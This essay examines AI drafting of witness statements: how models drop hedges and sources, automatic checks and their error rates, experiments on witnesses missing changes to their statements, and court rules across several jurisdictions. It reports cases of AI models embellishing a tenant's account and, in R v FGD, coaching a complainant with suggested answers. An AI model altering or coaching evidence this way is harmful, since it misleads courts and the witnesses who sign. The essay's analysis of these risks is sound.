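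A model may also embellish what a person wrote. In Lauritsen and Westermann's experiment, a tenant had written only that a leak had ruined a computer. GPT-4o described the computer as essential to the tenant's personal and professional life and added that the damage had caused financial loss and significant inconvenience. Lauritsen and Westermann did not count this as a hallucination, because they reserved that term for entirely new facts and thought some elaboration could be useful in an argument. In a sworn statement, however, the tenant would be swearing to a description of how they used the computer that they never gave.

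Another prototype they cite, from the Canadian legal-information group CLEO, helps people without lawyers tell their stories. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a benchmark, includes a similar drafting task in which a model must write a statement of facts from hearing transcripts in child-welfare cases, with direct quotations and proper attribution. A lawyer files that document to persuade a judge, so the task also allows persuasive language, which a witness statement should avoid.

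Axon's Draft One, a tool already in use, has placeholders that serve a similar purpose to follow-up questions, but they disappear with the first draft. A claim record would keep an unanswered question on file, so a supervisor or a court could see that nobody had asked it.

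## Checking the draft against the declarant's account

Even when the claim records are complete, a model can write a sentence that departs from them, so somebody has to compare the draft with the records before the declarant signs. Software can do much of this comparison, but only the declarant knows what they meant. The software should check the draft first, because reading a wrong draft can change what a witness remembers.

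### Automatic checks

Every automatic check has to match each draft sentence with the right claim, which the links in the claim records make possible.

The simplest check uses a list of hedges such as "maybe", "about" and "to the best of my recollection". A program searches the declarant's words for each listed phrase and flags the matching draft sentence if it lacks that phrase. It would flag a draft that turned S3 into "It was 4.10 pm." The list needs rules for negation, because "I'm sure" and "I'm not sure" share a word but mean different things. A typical rule looks for "not" or "never" just before a listed word and reverses its meaning. The check can still miss a change to S6. A draft that says "I don't remember the alarm sounding" would pass because it contains "don't remember", as the supervisor's own sentence does, even though the new wording suggests that the alarm was silent.

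Counting hedges across a whole document is riskier. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) scored models' explanations by counting confidence words such as "clearly", subtracting uncertainty words such as "perhaps", and dividing by length. That works for comparing thousands of texts, but in a single statement, the drafting AI could move "to the best of my recollection" from S3 to S1 without changing the total, making the supervisor seem unsure about the forklift and surer about the time.

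A language model can find hedges that nobody thought to list. Liu and Cohan used one to extract the hedge from each sentence of other models' answers, then compared its results with 300 samples they had labelled by hand. It found every hedge in those samples, and 97% of the phrases it extracted were correct. However, they had told the answering models to use at most one hedge per sentence, and they discarded sentences with more. S2 and S3 each contain two, and witnesses' speech is less tidy than model-written answers, so accuracy on interviews could be lower. This check would probably detect the removal of "I'm not good with speeds" from S2, a phrase unlikely to be on anyone's list. It would not detect the removal of Dana as the source in S4, because "Dana told me" isn't a hedge.

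An entailment test asks whether one sentence follows from another. "The driver was on his phone" doesn't follow from "I think the driver was on his phone, because he was looking down", so the test should flag that draft of S5. But even a perfect test would pass a draft of S1 that left out "I saw", because "The forklift came round the end of the aisle" follows from "I saw the forklift come round the end of the aisle". Testing whether the account also follows from the draft would catch this, since the draft doesn't imply that the supervisor saw anything, but it would flag every harmless omission too.

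The most flexible check is to have a second model compare each draft sentence with the declarant's words, as Belem and colleagues did to measure certainty. This model can compare the strength of hedges, so it could detect that "probably 10 miles an hour" is firmer than the "maybe" in S2. If the prompt covers only certainty and source, though, the model would miss the loss of "afterwards" from S4. "Dana told me that the brakes had been reported the week before" sounds just as sure and still names her as the source, but the supervisor may now appear to have known before the accident.

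| Check | Change it should catch | Change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | S3 becomes "It was 4.10 pm." | S6 becomes "I don't remember the alarm sounding." |
| Hedge extraction by a model | S2 loses "I'm not good with speeds" | S4 loses "Dana told me afterwards that" |
| Entailment, from account to draft | S5 becomes "The driver was on his phone." | S1 loses "I saw" |
| Comparison of certainty and source by a second model | S2 has "probably" in place of "maybe" | S4 loses "afterwards" |

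These examples come from reasoning about how each check works, not from a trial of real software.

A second model also needs careful instructions. Belem and colleagues validated their comparison only for pairs of texts that make the same claim, and they say that other uses need separate validation. S6 would need it if the draft said "The alarm did not sound". Their study treated order-dependent answers as ties, which was reasonable because it was concerned with averages and further analysis suggested that most of those pairs really were ties. A drafting tool should send such pairs to a person, because a pair that isn't a tie could contain a lost qualifier.

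The layout of the prompt can also change a model's answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models who was at fault in everyday disputes, varying where the instructions appeared and whether the verdict or the explanation came first. Verdicts agreed across these versions only 67.6% of the time. A model checking a draft should be more consistent, because whether a "maybe" is missing is less debatable than who is at fault, but a firm should still test the exact prompt it will use.

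### Measuring what survived

Three measures describe how well a draft preserves an account:

- **Retention** = qualifiers kept ÷ qualifiers in the claim records
- **Source accuracy** = claims whose source the draft states correctly ÷ claims with a recorded source
- **False-hedge rate** = unqualified claims that gain a hedge ÷ all unqualified claims

A qualifier counts as kept only if it is still attached to the same claim and is about as strong as before. All three measures cover only the claims that appear in the draft. Omitted claims need a separate count, because a lawyer may rightly leave out irrelevant material.

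A draft can do well on one measure and badly on another. The smooth draft of the supervisor's evidence keeps none of the six qualifiers and states none of the sources, but its false-hedge rate is a perfect 0%. A draft that kept all the supervisor's words but put "to the best of my recollection" before every line would score 100% for retention and source accuracy, but its false-hedge rate would also be 100%, because S1 and S4 would both gain a hedge.

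Consider a statement with 40 claims, of which 25 have one qualifier each. The draft drops the qualifier from 4 of them and leaves the other 36 claims intact. Retention is 21 ÷ 25, or 84%. A checker that catches 90% of altered claims and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would produce, on average:

- true flags: 0.9 × 4 = 3.6
- false flags: 0.1 × 36 = 3.6

The reviewer would see about seven flags, half of them false. If the reviewer acted correctly on every one, average retention would rise to 98.4%. But if the checker has an independent 90% chance of catching each of the four altered claims, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34%. About one statement in three would therefore still go to the declarant with a qualifier missing.

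The share of flags that are real depends heavily on the quality of the draft.

| Altered claims out of 40 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 19% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 75% |

When a better drafting tool alters fewer claims, a larger share of the same checker's flags are false. If only one claim in the draft has been altered, about four flags in five are false, and a reviewer who has dismissed several in a row may dismiss the correct one too.

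If a second checker had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two together would catch 99% of altered claims, but the average number of false flags would rise from 3.6 to 6.8. Two language models probably miss some of the same alterations, so the real gain would be smaller. The extra flags still seem worth having, because dismissing one takes seconds and a missed qualifier may come up in cross-examination.

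### What a proper test set would need

The 90% and 10% in this example are assumptions. To measure the real rates, researchers would need recorded interviews paired with statements written from them. The interviewees should describe a staged or filmed event, so that researchers know what happened and legal privilege doesn't prevent them from sharing the records. The interviews should contain second-hand reports, inferences, estimates and gaps in memory. They should include polite uses of "I think", to show whether a checker requires a statement to keep hedges that express no doubt.

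Both lawyers and models should write statements from the interviews. Some errors will occur naturally, and researchers can plant others so that they have enough of each kind. The set also needs plenty of faithful sentences worded quite differently from the interviews, because these are most likely to cause false flags.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took two precautions that would be useful here. Two reviewers examined 100 of their altered stories to check that each alteration changed only what was intended, and 94% passed every check. The researchers also excluded the model that wrote the alterations from the group that judged the stories, in case it favoured its own text.

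Several people, including lawyers, should label each sentence independently, and the published results should show where they disagreed. If a qualifier is ambiguous, researchers can ask the interviewee what they meant. Part of the set should stay private so that future models can't train on it.

To measure a catch rate near 90% to within 3 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, researchers need about 384 altered claims (1.96<sup>2</sup> × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03<sup>2</sup>). At four altered claims per statement, that takes 96 statements, so a few dozen would not be enough. The number should be higher still, because errors in the same statement tend to resemble each other.

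### Do witnesses notice changes to their own statements?

Lawyers generally rely on the declarant to read the draft and object to anything wrong. *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2017) tested how well people do this. The participants, nearly all students, watched a film of a staged assault lasting under three minutes, then typed and printed their own accounts. An experimenter secretly changed up to four details in the file. One change gave a bystander red hair, and another had the attacker push the victim to the ground.

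Later, the participants read the altered printout, which they believed was their own work. An interviewer then asked them about ten details in it, including the altered ones. The researchers ran the experiment three times with different delays.

| Delay before rereading | Participants | Changes made | Noticed while reading or in the interview | Noticed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 29 | 82 | 74.4% | 89.0% |
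| 48 hours | 40 | 108 | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| About a month | 32 | 78 | 37.2% | 53.8% |

The last column includes changes that participants pointed out only after a questionnaire told them that some people's statements had been altered. Real declarants get no such hint, so the second-to-last column is the better guide to them. In that column, participants at one month did not point out more than 60% of the changes.

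Forgetting doesn't fully explain the result, since participants had described over 97% of these details correctly in their original accounts. The kind of detail also mattered. After a month, 72% of participants eventually noticed the false push to the ground, but only 10% noticed that the bystanders now walked away with their bicycles instead of riding them. Dropping "about" from a statement is surely more like the bicycle change than the false push, so declarants may miss it too.

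In some ways the experiment made altered details easier to notice than they are in practice. The participants had typed the statements themselves, and the interviewer drew their attention to each altered detail. A declarant reading somebody else's draft of an interview has neither advantage. But nobody asked the participants to look for mistakes, and a real witness facing punishment for a false statement has more reason to be careful.

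Sagana and colleagues also describe an experiment by Christianson and colleagues (2007), in which participants did know to look for mistakes. The experimenter made six changes while transcribing each person's account of a mock crime. Participants who read the statement aloud found 71.6% of the changes, while those who listened to the experimenter read it found 15%. That difference matters for a lawyer who reads a draft to a client over the telephone. Sagana and colleagues review another study, by van Bergen and colleagues (2010), in which people found 55% of the changes after a day and 27.5% after two weeks.

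Some experiments find better detection. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) mentions experiments in which witnesses to a filmed crime chose a face from a line-up and the researchers then swapped the photograph. Participants accepted at most 6% of the swaps. But a single, distinctive face that the witness has just chosen is probably easier to check than a statement with dozens of sentences.

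People also overestimate how many changes they would notice. *This is the person you selected* (2014) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and were then given the wrong photograph. They missed 87% of the swaps, yet most were confident they would have spotted one. A declarant's assurance that they read the draft carefully is therefore weak evidence that the draft is accurate.

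### What an altered account does to memory

A declarant who accepts a mistake may come to remember it as true. Stille and colleagues showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping and asked them to rate their agreement with statements such as "The older man wears glasses". The experimenters used hidden stickers to change three of each person's answers, then asked the participants to explain them.

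Participants corrected 61% of the changed answers and accepted the other 39%. When they later answered questions about the film, 68% of the accepted answers had moved in the direction of the change. Only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. There was no delay between the stages, and some participants may have wanted to be consistent, so the researchers are cautious about claiming a lasting change in memory.

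Only eight people suspected tampering, and the others who objected blamed themselves. "I was sloppy when I filled this out," one said. When participants corrected an answer, only 17% of the new marks matched the original, and 64% fell on the side of the false answer. Some of that may be because a mark near the end of the line had little room to drift the other way. Still, a witness who corrects a draft from memory may restore only part of what they first said. Participants also accepted smaller changes more readily than larger ones, so witnesses may readily accept a draft that drops a qualifier.

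*Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) reports a similar test, run online. Students watched a slideshow of a theft and answered ten questions on 15-point scales, such as how tall the thief was. About 15 minutes later, the program showed them their answers with three moved by four points. For half of the students, it labelled the answers as another participant's. On the final test, people changed 61% of the altered answers and 41% of the others. When an altered answer changed, it moved towards the false version 81.5% of the time. The average shift was about one point, so people's memories moved only part of the way towards the false answers.

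It is unclear how many of these students noticed. Only 4% described anything close to the real purpose of the study, but up to 36% may have had some suspicion. *Memory blindness* (2016) reports that most participants missed the changes. It adds an experiment in which people picked a suspect from a line-up and later saw a different face presented as their choice. According to *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018), over half missed the swap, and 54% of those people chose someone different when they saw the line-up again, compared with 13% of those who had noticed.

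Noticing an error seems to protect memory, although people who notice may have had better memories to begin with. Either way, someone else should check a draft for mistakes before the declarant reads it, because each mistake the declarant misses may affect what they later say in court.

Cochran and colleagues see a similar process in a real American case, *State v. Lawson*. A woman critically wounded in a 2003 shooting gave conflicting accounts in the first hours. Two days later, the police asked her leading questions in hospital, and she identified the gunman as a man she had seen at her campsite. Weeks afterwards she did not remember the interview, but she came to believe her answers when she reviewed them. At trial she said she "always knew it was him". Prosecutors dismissed the charges against the man in 2014, more than eight years after his conviction. Nobody can be certain what changed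 her memory, and her injuries and the leading questions make this an extreme case.

### When the change concerns confidence

Most of these experiments altered facts, whereas removing "maybe" alters the record of how sure the witness was. Greenspan and Loftus's *Eyewitness Confidence Malleability* tested this kind of change more directly. A week after a properly run line-up, the researchers asked some participants questions that falsely implied they had been more confident than they had reported. Those participants later remembered having been more confident. Participants who received no feedback also remembered more confidence than they had expressed.

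This experiment most closely resembles a draft that drops a qualifier. If the supervisor reads "It was 4.10 pm" in a statement that is supposed to be in their own words, they may conclude that they were sure of the time when interviewed. Greenspan and Loftus advise police to record a witness's confidence verbatim at the first identification.

The experiment used line-ups, not written statements. To test statements directly, researchers would remove "I think" or "to the best of my recollection" from people's own statements, then measure whether the people noticed and how certain they felt a month later.

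### Interviews conducted by AI

A drafting tool that asks its own follow-up questions could affect memory before any draft exists. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan et al., 2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime. Some then answered questions from a language-model chatbot, five of which were misleading. These people formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group and 1.7 times as many as people who answered a written survey. The number had not fallen a week later.

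The researchers wrote the misleading questions on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot with neutral questions would do the same harm. The model they used is also old by now. But a misleading question seems to be more persuasive in a conversation than on a form, so a lawyer has good reason to approve the wording of follow-up questions before a tool asks them.

### Designing the declarant's review

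In the experiments on altered statements, people had to detect changes by comparing a document with their memory. A review screen can make the task easier by showing the original words as well, so that the declarant compares two pieces of text. For an inaccurate draft of S2, the screen might look like this:

| Your words in the interview (02:19) | The draft | Missing from the draft |
|---|---|---|
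| "It was going fast, maybe ten miles an hour, I'm not good with speeds." | "The forklift was going fast, at 10 miles an hour." | "maybe"; "I'm not good with speeds" |

The lawyer or the software would normally restore the missing words before the supervisor saw the sentence. If someone has a reason to leave them out, the supervisor should see what is missing and answer an open question, such as "How would you put this?", because an "Approve" button encourages a quick yes. If the supervisor wants to change what they said in the interview, the new entry in the claim record should give the reason, since they may have remembered the events better or may be relying on something they have read since.

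The declarant should give a separate answer for each claim that is qualified, second-hand, inferred or in dispute, and can read the rest as ordinary paragraphs. This is a sensible compromise, because checking every claim separately would be more thorough, but people who press the same key 40 times tend to stop reading. The declarant should still read the whole statement at the end, since accurate sentences can give a false impression when read together.

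Some of these practices have better evidence than others.

| Practice | Evidence from the experiments described here |
|---|---|
| Have the declarant read the draft aloud, not listen to it | Tested directly: 71.6% of changes found, against 15% |
| Review the draft within days | Supported by lower detection after two weeks and after a month |
| Warn the declarant that the draft may contain errors | Tested on people reading an AI-written report about an incident, not their own statement |
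| Ask about claims one at a time | Used by Sagana and colleagues, but without a comparison group |
| Show each sentence beside the original words | Not tested |
| Mark removed qualifiers | Not tested |
| Run automatic checks before the declarant sees the draft | Not tested, but errors that people missed had more effect on later answers |
| Keep the recording and every draft | Not a way to help the declarant notice errors, but it lets others find them |

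Side-by-side display and marked qualifiers are promising mainly because they don't rely on memory. But a declarant may still overlook a marked change, just as experienced officers overlooked the planted knife. Developers could test for this with invented interviews, but they should never plant errors in a real statement to test the declarant's attention, since the declarant might come to remember the planted detail.

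Sagana and colleagues recommend that courts check witness statements against video recordings of the interviews. Courts can do this only if someone has kept the recording. The drafts also show whether a qualifier such as "maybe" disappeared in the transcript, in the model's first version or in a lawyer's edit, and whether the declarant ever saw a version that contained it.

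## Court rules on using AI to prepare witness evidence

An AI drafting system could preserve every qualifier a witness used and still break a court's rules. Courts in New South Wales and Ireland bar the use of generative AI to write witness evidence, even if the result is accurate, and England may follow. Elsewhere, including Singapore and parts of the United States, people are allowed to use it if they take responsibility for the document or disclose what the software did.

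### The ban in New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales regulates generative AI through Practice Note SC Gen 23, which applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. The Chief Justice issued it in November 2024 and revised it on 28 January 2025, six days before it took effect. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts the Supreme Court's note and any later amendments. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does the same from 12 January 2026. According to Bartier Perry's *Using Gen AI in legal proceedings* (2025), the Land and Environment Court has issued a note identical to the Supreme Court's. Federal cases heard in Sydney come under the Federal Court of Australia's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note* (2026), which stresses responsible use.

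SC Gen 23 prohibits using generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit, witness statement or character reference, or for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing" a witness's written evidence. The document must disclose that generative AI was not used in these ways.

The words "strengthening or diluting" cover edits that make a witness sound more or less certain. A model breaks the rule if it deletes "I think" from S5 or adds "to the best of my recollection" to S1. "Rephrasing" also covers edits that keep the meaning, so the rule bars a model from changing "I'm not good with speeds" to "I am a poor judge of speed".

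The note's definition of generative AI excludes tools that only correct spelling or grammar, transcribe, translate or format text, and don't otherwise generate substantive content. Lawyers may use generative AI for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting an affidavit, to produce chronologies and witness lists, and to summarise or review documents and transcripts. Some confidential material, such as documents produced on subpoena, may go into an AI program only if it stays within a controlled system and isn't used to train the model. In exceptional cases, the court can allow someone to use AI to prepare an exhibit to an affidavit.

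The permission to summarise transcripts leaves a gap. Suppose a model reduces S2 to "Fast, approx. 10 mph" and a solicitor who hasn't read the transcript writes the affidavit from that summary. The supervisor's "maybe" is missing from the affidavit, although the model wrote none of it. The wording gives the solicitor a reasonable argument that the summary was preparatory and the disclosure is therefore true, though a court might disagree.

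Ireland has adopted much of the same language. The Courts Service of Ireland's *New Practice Directions issued on the responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) announced rules for the High Court and Court of Appeal from 1 September 2026. Affidavits and witness statements in the High Court must include a declaration that generative AI was not used to generate their substantive content, including by rephrasing the evidence, according to Mondaq's *New High Court Practice Direction On The Responsible Use Of GenAI* (2026). The DSBA's notice to Dublin solicitors, *New High Court Practice Direction HC142* (2026), adds that the declaration goes in one of the opening paragraphs and can still be made if AI was used for purely administrative tasks.

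The Irish declaration also states that the document reflects the declarant's own "personal knowledge, recollection and evidence". S4 fits that description only if it keeps Dana's name.

### The first English proposal

England's general rules on witness statements don't mention AI. In January 2025, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, set up a working group to consider whether they should. The group's interim report, published in February 2026, quotes a comment in the White Book, a standard guide to civil procedure, that the existing "own words" requirement generally appeared to rule out drafting with generative AI.

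The group proposed making this explicit for trial statements prepared with a lawyer's help. The lawyer would declare that AI had not generated the content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" it. This wording is almost the same as that used in New South Wales. A statement for an interim hearing would need only the name of the lawyer responsible for it. Transcription, spelling correction and formatting would still need no declaration, as "administrative uses".

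The group recognised that lawyers might use AI to better express what a witness had said, just as they do unaided, but thought this appeared to go beyond what Practice Direction 57AC allows. It also pointed out that no general rule requires lawyers to verify an automatic transcript. It warned that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless lawyers have to keep notes or audio of the interview.

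Respondents disagreed most about witness statements. The law firm CMS reports that the Bar Council supported a declaration because tools that enhance text could produce conclusions the witness might not have reached alone. The Law Society suggested that court guidance could come before any change to the rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Update On Consultation Responses Regarding Use Of AI* (2026) reports that by June the working group was asking whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination already gave enough protection.

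### A witness who rehearsed with AI

The same month, in *R v FGD* (2026), three Court of Appeal judges considered what a court should do after AI has influenced a witness. The case arose from a rape trial at Lewes in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness. Partway through their cross-examination, the complainant produced screenshots showing where they had been on the night in question. The trial judge ordered a full download of their phone.

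The download contained two documents with a summary of the complainant's account and 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court. The defence suspected a human coach, but the appeal proceeded on the basis that the documents came from AI. The documents included a promise to show the complainant how "strong and consistent" their account was.

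English law lets lawyers familiarise a witness with court procedure but prohibits coaching a witness on their evidence. The trial judge decided that the documents amounted to coaching and that a fair trial was impossible, so the case had to stop. The Court of Appeal agreed to a retrial for two main reasons. First, the complainant had given their main evidence in a recorded police interview, apparently years before they used AI, so only their answers in cross-examination were open to suspicion. Second, the jury could read the AI's whole side of the conversation, whereas human coaching usually happens in private and leaves no such record.

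The judges still warned that witnesses "should be firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare their evidence, and that in an extreme case a court might have to consider excluding such evidence. Mondaq's *Your Witness, Or The Chatbot's?* argues that the ban on coaching applies equally in civil cases and to written evidence.

A civil court could find the problem harder to repair because a civil witness's main evidence is usually the written statement itself, whereas the complainant's early interview was on video. If AI helped to write the statement and nobody kept the original interview, the court has no account unaffected by AI to use instead. The supervisor's recording could therefore preserve the supervisor's evidence even if a later draft proved unreliable.

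### From "generated" to "generated or influenced"

The Civil Justice Council issued its final report, with 15 recommendations, on 29 October 2026. The report's proposal on witness statements is wider than the one the Council had consulted on.

| | Interim proposal, February 2026 | Final recommendation, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The lawyer | The witness |
| Statements covered | Trial statements prepared with a lawyer | Statements by witnesses of fact, with or without a lawyer |
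| What they declare | AI did not generate the content, including by rephrasing it | AI did not generate or influence the substantive content |
| Main exception | Statements not for trial | Procedural or interim statements that lawyers prepare and sign themselves |

Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) quotes the definitions of generating and influencing substantive content. Generating means the "production or modification" of the content by an AI tool, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". Influencing means using a tool that doesn't produce the content but "affects its selection, analysis, development or evaluation". The CJC's final report describes either use in a witness statement as "analogous to witness coaching".

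Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) describes an exception for lawyers to the declaration about AI use. A solicitor who signs a statement about missed deadlines and correspondence would not need to make the declaration. But Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) explains that the exception doesn't cover lawyers who give evidence as witnesses of fact. A solicitor who saw an accident while visiting a warehouse would have to make the declaration like any other witness of fact.

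According to SCL, the Society for Computers & Law, the recommendation is concerned with AI's effect on the evidence, and checking the finished text for obvious errors would not settle whether AI had influenced it. The recommendation doesn't ban any tool, and parties would not need the court's permission to use AI or have to give details of the tool. Under a different rule, expert witnesses could use AI to generate or influence their reports if they declared it and gave enough information for the other side to test the results.

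Switching the declaration from the lawyer to the witness is difficult in practice, because a witness can promise not to have used ChatGPT but has no way of knowing whether the solicitor's software summarised the interview or suggested a paragraph order. Lewis Silkin advises firms to keep records and give witnesses enough information to make the declaration honestly. It would make more sense for the witness to sign for their own work on the draft and the lawyer to sign for the firm's.

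The recommendations had no legal force as of 23 November 2026, when Lewis Silkin's article described them as awaiting the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) suggests that changes could come in the April update.

### Courts that allow AI and ask for responsibility or disclosure

Singapore's guide has applied in its Supreme Court, State Courts and Family Justice Courts since October 2024. *A survey of guidance on the use of generative artificial intelligence* explains that court users may prepare documents with generative AI but remain responsible for the contents. They don't have to volunteer that they used it, though the court may ask them to declare that they followed the guide. The main safeguard is the person who signs. If S6 became "The alarm did not sound" in a Singapore affidavit, the fault would be the false sentence, whether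 a person or AI wrote it.

The United States has no single rule. Some judges issue standing orders for all their cases, and some courts have local rules. One example in the Civil Justice Council's interim report is the Northern District of Texas, where a party that uses generative AI to prepare a brief must disclose this on the first page. That rule concerns briefs, in which lawyers argue the law, so it doesn't on its face cover a witness's declaration.

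A broader order by Magistrate Judge Arteaga in Pennsylvania applies to any "paper filed with the Court" in his cases, which appears to include a declaration attached to a motion. The person filing must identify which portions AI generated, name the tool and explain how they used it. They must also certify that they have verified every citation to the law or the record.

These orders respond mainly to invented cases. A lawyer could check every citation in a filing and certify it truthfully without noticing that the supervisor's "maybe" had disappeared. Identifying the AI-generated portions is more useful because the other side then knows which sentences to compare with the interview, if they can obtain a record of it.

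### Laws on AI-written police reports

American legislatures have made separate rules for police reports. Under California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, a report written with AI must disclose that fact, and the officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, and must record who used the tool and which footage or audio the tool worked from. A 2025 Utah law is less demanding, requiring a disclaimer and the author's certification that they checked the report for accuracy.

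The duty to keep the first draft addresses a weakness of Axon's Draft One, which discards that draft by default. In California, the defence can now find out whether the software or the officer left out "she told me", although only the recording shows whether she made the statement.

Civil courts have mostly not copied this duty. SC Gen 23 requires experts who have permission to use AI to keep records of how they used it, including prompts, unless the court excuses them. It has no equivalent for affidavits, presumably because people aren't allowed to use AI to write them. Without such records, a declarant accused of breaking the ban would have little evidence that they hadn't. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), from the Queensland Law Society's journal, advises lawyers who tidy a witness's account with a chatbot to keep the first draft, so they can show that the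 tool introduced no fabrication.

### Should courts ban it, require a declaration or allow it?

The argument for strict rules begins with the purpose of a witness statement, which is to stand in for what the witness would have told the judge in person. The wording is therefore part of the evidence. A judge who reads "maybe ten miles an hour, I'm not good with speeds" learns the supervisor's estimate of the forklift's speed and also that the supervisor doubts it. A model's tidied version removes that doubt even if it keeps the estimate.

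AI's influence on a statement can also be hard to detect later. Reed Smith's *A(I) believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* (2026) describes a case in which an English court could not be sure that statements were in the witnesses' own words. The court was given no satisfactory explanation, so it treated the evidence with caution. Reed Smith warns that once AI has been used, a court may be unable to tell whether its help was cosmetic or affected the substance.

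The experiments support some of this concern. The models that Belem and colleagues tested changed how certain statements sounded despite careful instructions, and the people Sagana and colleagues tested overlooked many changes to their own statements. A witness may therefore honestly sign an altered sentence and defend it in cross-examination, leaving the court without its usual way to expose the error.

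Critics can reply that lawyers have always rephrased witnesses' evidence. Police officers do too, and Milne and colleagues found errors in every statement they checked. A rule against AI rephrasing does not stop a solicitor from deleting "I think" by hand. If the aim is a faithful statement, it would be more consistent to test the statement itself, whoever wrote it.

Supporters of a ban can point out that a solicitor, unlike a model, owes duties to the court, can explain an edit and can lose their livelihood for inventing evidence. This is only a partial answer, because the solicitor still owes those duties when using a model. The Civil Justice Council relied on that point when it decided against AI declarations for pleadings and skeleton arguments. A witness statement differs because it is supposed to contain the witness's account, not the lawyer's, which is a good reason to limit rewriting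 by both solicitors and models.

Translation is a difficult case for the strict view because a translator rewords every sentence and can easily lose a phrase like the Greek "if I remember well". Yet SC Gen 23 excludes tools that merely translate from its definition of generative AI. The English recommendation also accepts AI translation, provided that a human translator certifies it and the party supplies the original. A similar rule could work for AI rephrasing, under which the party would supply the transcript and the declarant would confirm the new wording. A court would have less reason to accept rephrasing, though, because a judge who can't read Greek needs a translation, whereas the supervisor's English was already clear.

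People without lawyers have the most to lose from a ban. The Civil Justice Council acknowledged in its interim report that they will inevitably use AI, many without understanding the risks, and that discouraging them could reduce access to justice. Its final recommendation would still apply to their statements. A tenant who struggles to write could be unable to sign the declaration for a truthful account because a chatbot had organised it into paragraphs. Gowling WLG notes that careless use by such litigants can harm both sides and produce very long documents, so leaving their use of AI entirely unregulated would also have drawbacks. The Council has called for urgent guidance.

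The present evidence easily justifies a ban on free rewriting, at least where the declarant has a lawyer who can do the work instead. A test based on "influence" is harder to defend. It closes the gap in the New South Wales rules, because a summary that drops "maybe" has clearly affected the selection of content, but it also covers tools that would restore the "maybe".

### Which drafting tools would comply?

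This table applies the New South Wales rule and the proposed English declaration to tasks that a drafting system might perform. The answers are interpretations of the wording, not court rulings, and assume that AI does nothing else in preparing the statement.

| Task | Permitted in New South Wales? | Could an English witness still sign the proposed declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the interview | Yes | Probably, if someone checks the transcript |
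| Sort the transcript by date | Yes | Unclear |
| Suggest follow-up questions | Probably | Probably not |
| Fill a fixed template with confirmed answers, without a model | Yes | Probably |
| Have a model choose the facts for a template | Probably not | No |
| Flag qualifiers missing from a draft | Probably | Unclear |
| Rewrite the account as finished prose | No | No |

Transcription is the safest use, but the English definition of "generate" includes unintentional changes. If a speech recogniser adds a "yes" before "I don't remember" or drops "I think", and the error reaches the statement, an AI tool has altered the evidence. The witness could sign in good faith and still be wrong, so someone should check the transcript against the audio before drafting from it. In New South Wales, a product that transcribes speech and then "cleans up" the text may fall outside the exception for tools that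 only transcribe.

New South Wales expressly allows **sorting by date** to produce a chronology. In England, the law firm Lewis Silkin worries that the term "influence" could cover ordering raw evidence or analysing interview transcripts. Order can affect meaning. For example, a timeline would put the brake report a week before the accident, even though the supervisor heard about it only afterwards. But most sorting is harmless, and lawyers already use software for it.

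Follow-up questions are difficult to classify because a good question is meant to affect the evidence. When a lawyer asks "How did you arrive at that time?", the supervisor's answer about the end of a break makes the statement more accurate. If a model suggested the question, it has arguably affected the "development" of the content, even though the supervisor supplied every word of the answer. New South Wales would probably treat a neutral question as preparatory work. A question such as "Did you look at the clock?" is riskier in any jurisdiction, and a tool that also suggested answers would resemble the AI coach in *R v FGD*.

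How the rules treat **template filling** depends on what fills the blanks. Ordinary form software generates nothing when it inserts "Dana Reid" and "the morning after the accident" into a sentence written by a lawyer. The statement still has to be in the witness's own words if practicable, so the supervisor should be able to change the template's wording. If a language model selects facts from the transcript to fill the blanks, the English definition of influence expressly covers that selection. In New South Wales, the model may also be generating or rephrasing evidence.

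The combination that looked most promising in the section on drafting methods (templates for sources, locked qualifiers and a model to smooth the transitions) would fail both tests, because the model would write part of the statement even if the locks worked perfectly. A firm in either jurisdiction would have to leave the final prose to a person.

**Automatic checking** shows most clearly why the English wording needs more work. Suppose a solicitor writes the statement unaided and accidentally omits "maybe" from S2. A model compares the draft with the transcript and flags the missing word, and the solicitor restores it. In New South Wales, the permission to review documents and transcripts probably covers this, provided the model doesn't write a replacement sentence. Under the English definition, the model has affected the "evaluation" of the content and, indirectly, the content itself. Read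 literally, that definition would let the supervisor sign the declaration if the solicitor left the error in, but not if the solicitor corrected it with the model's help.

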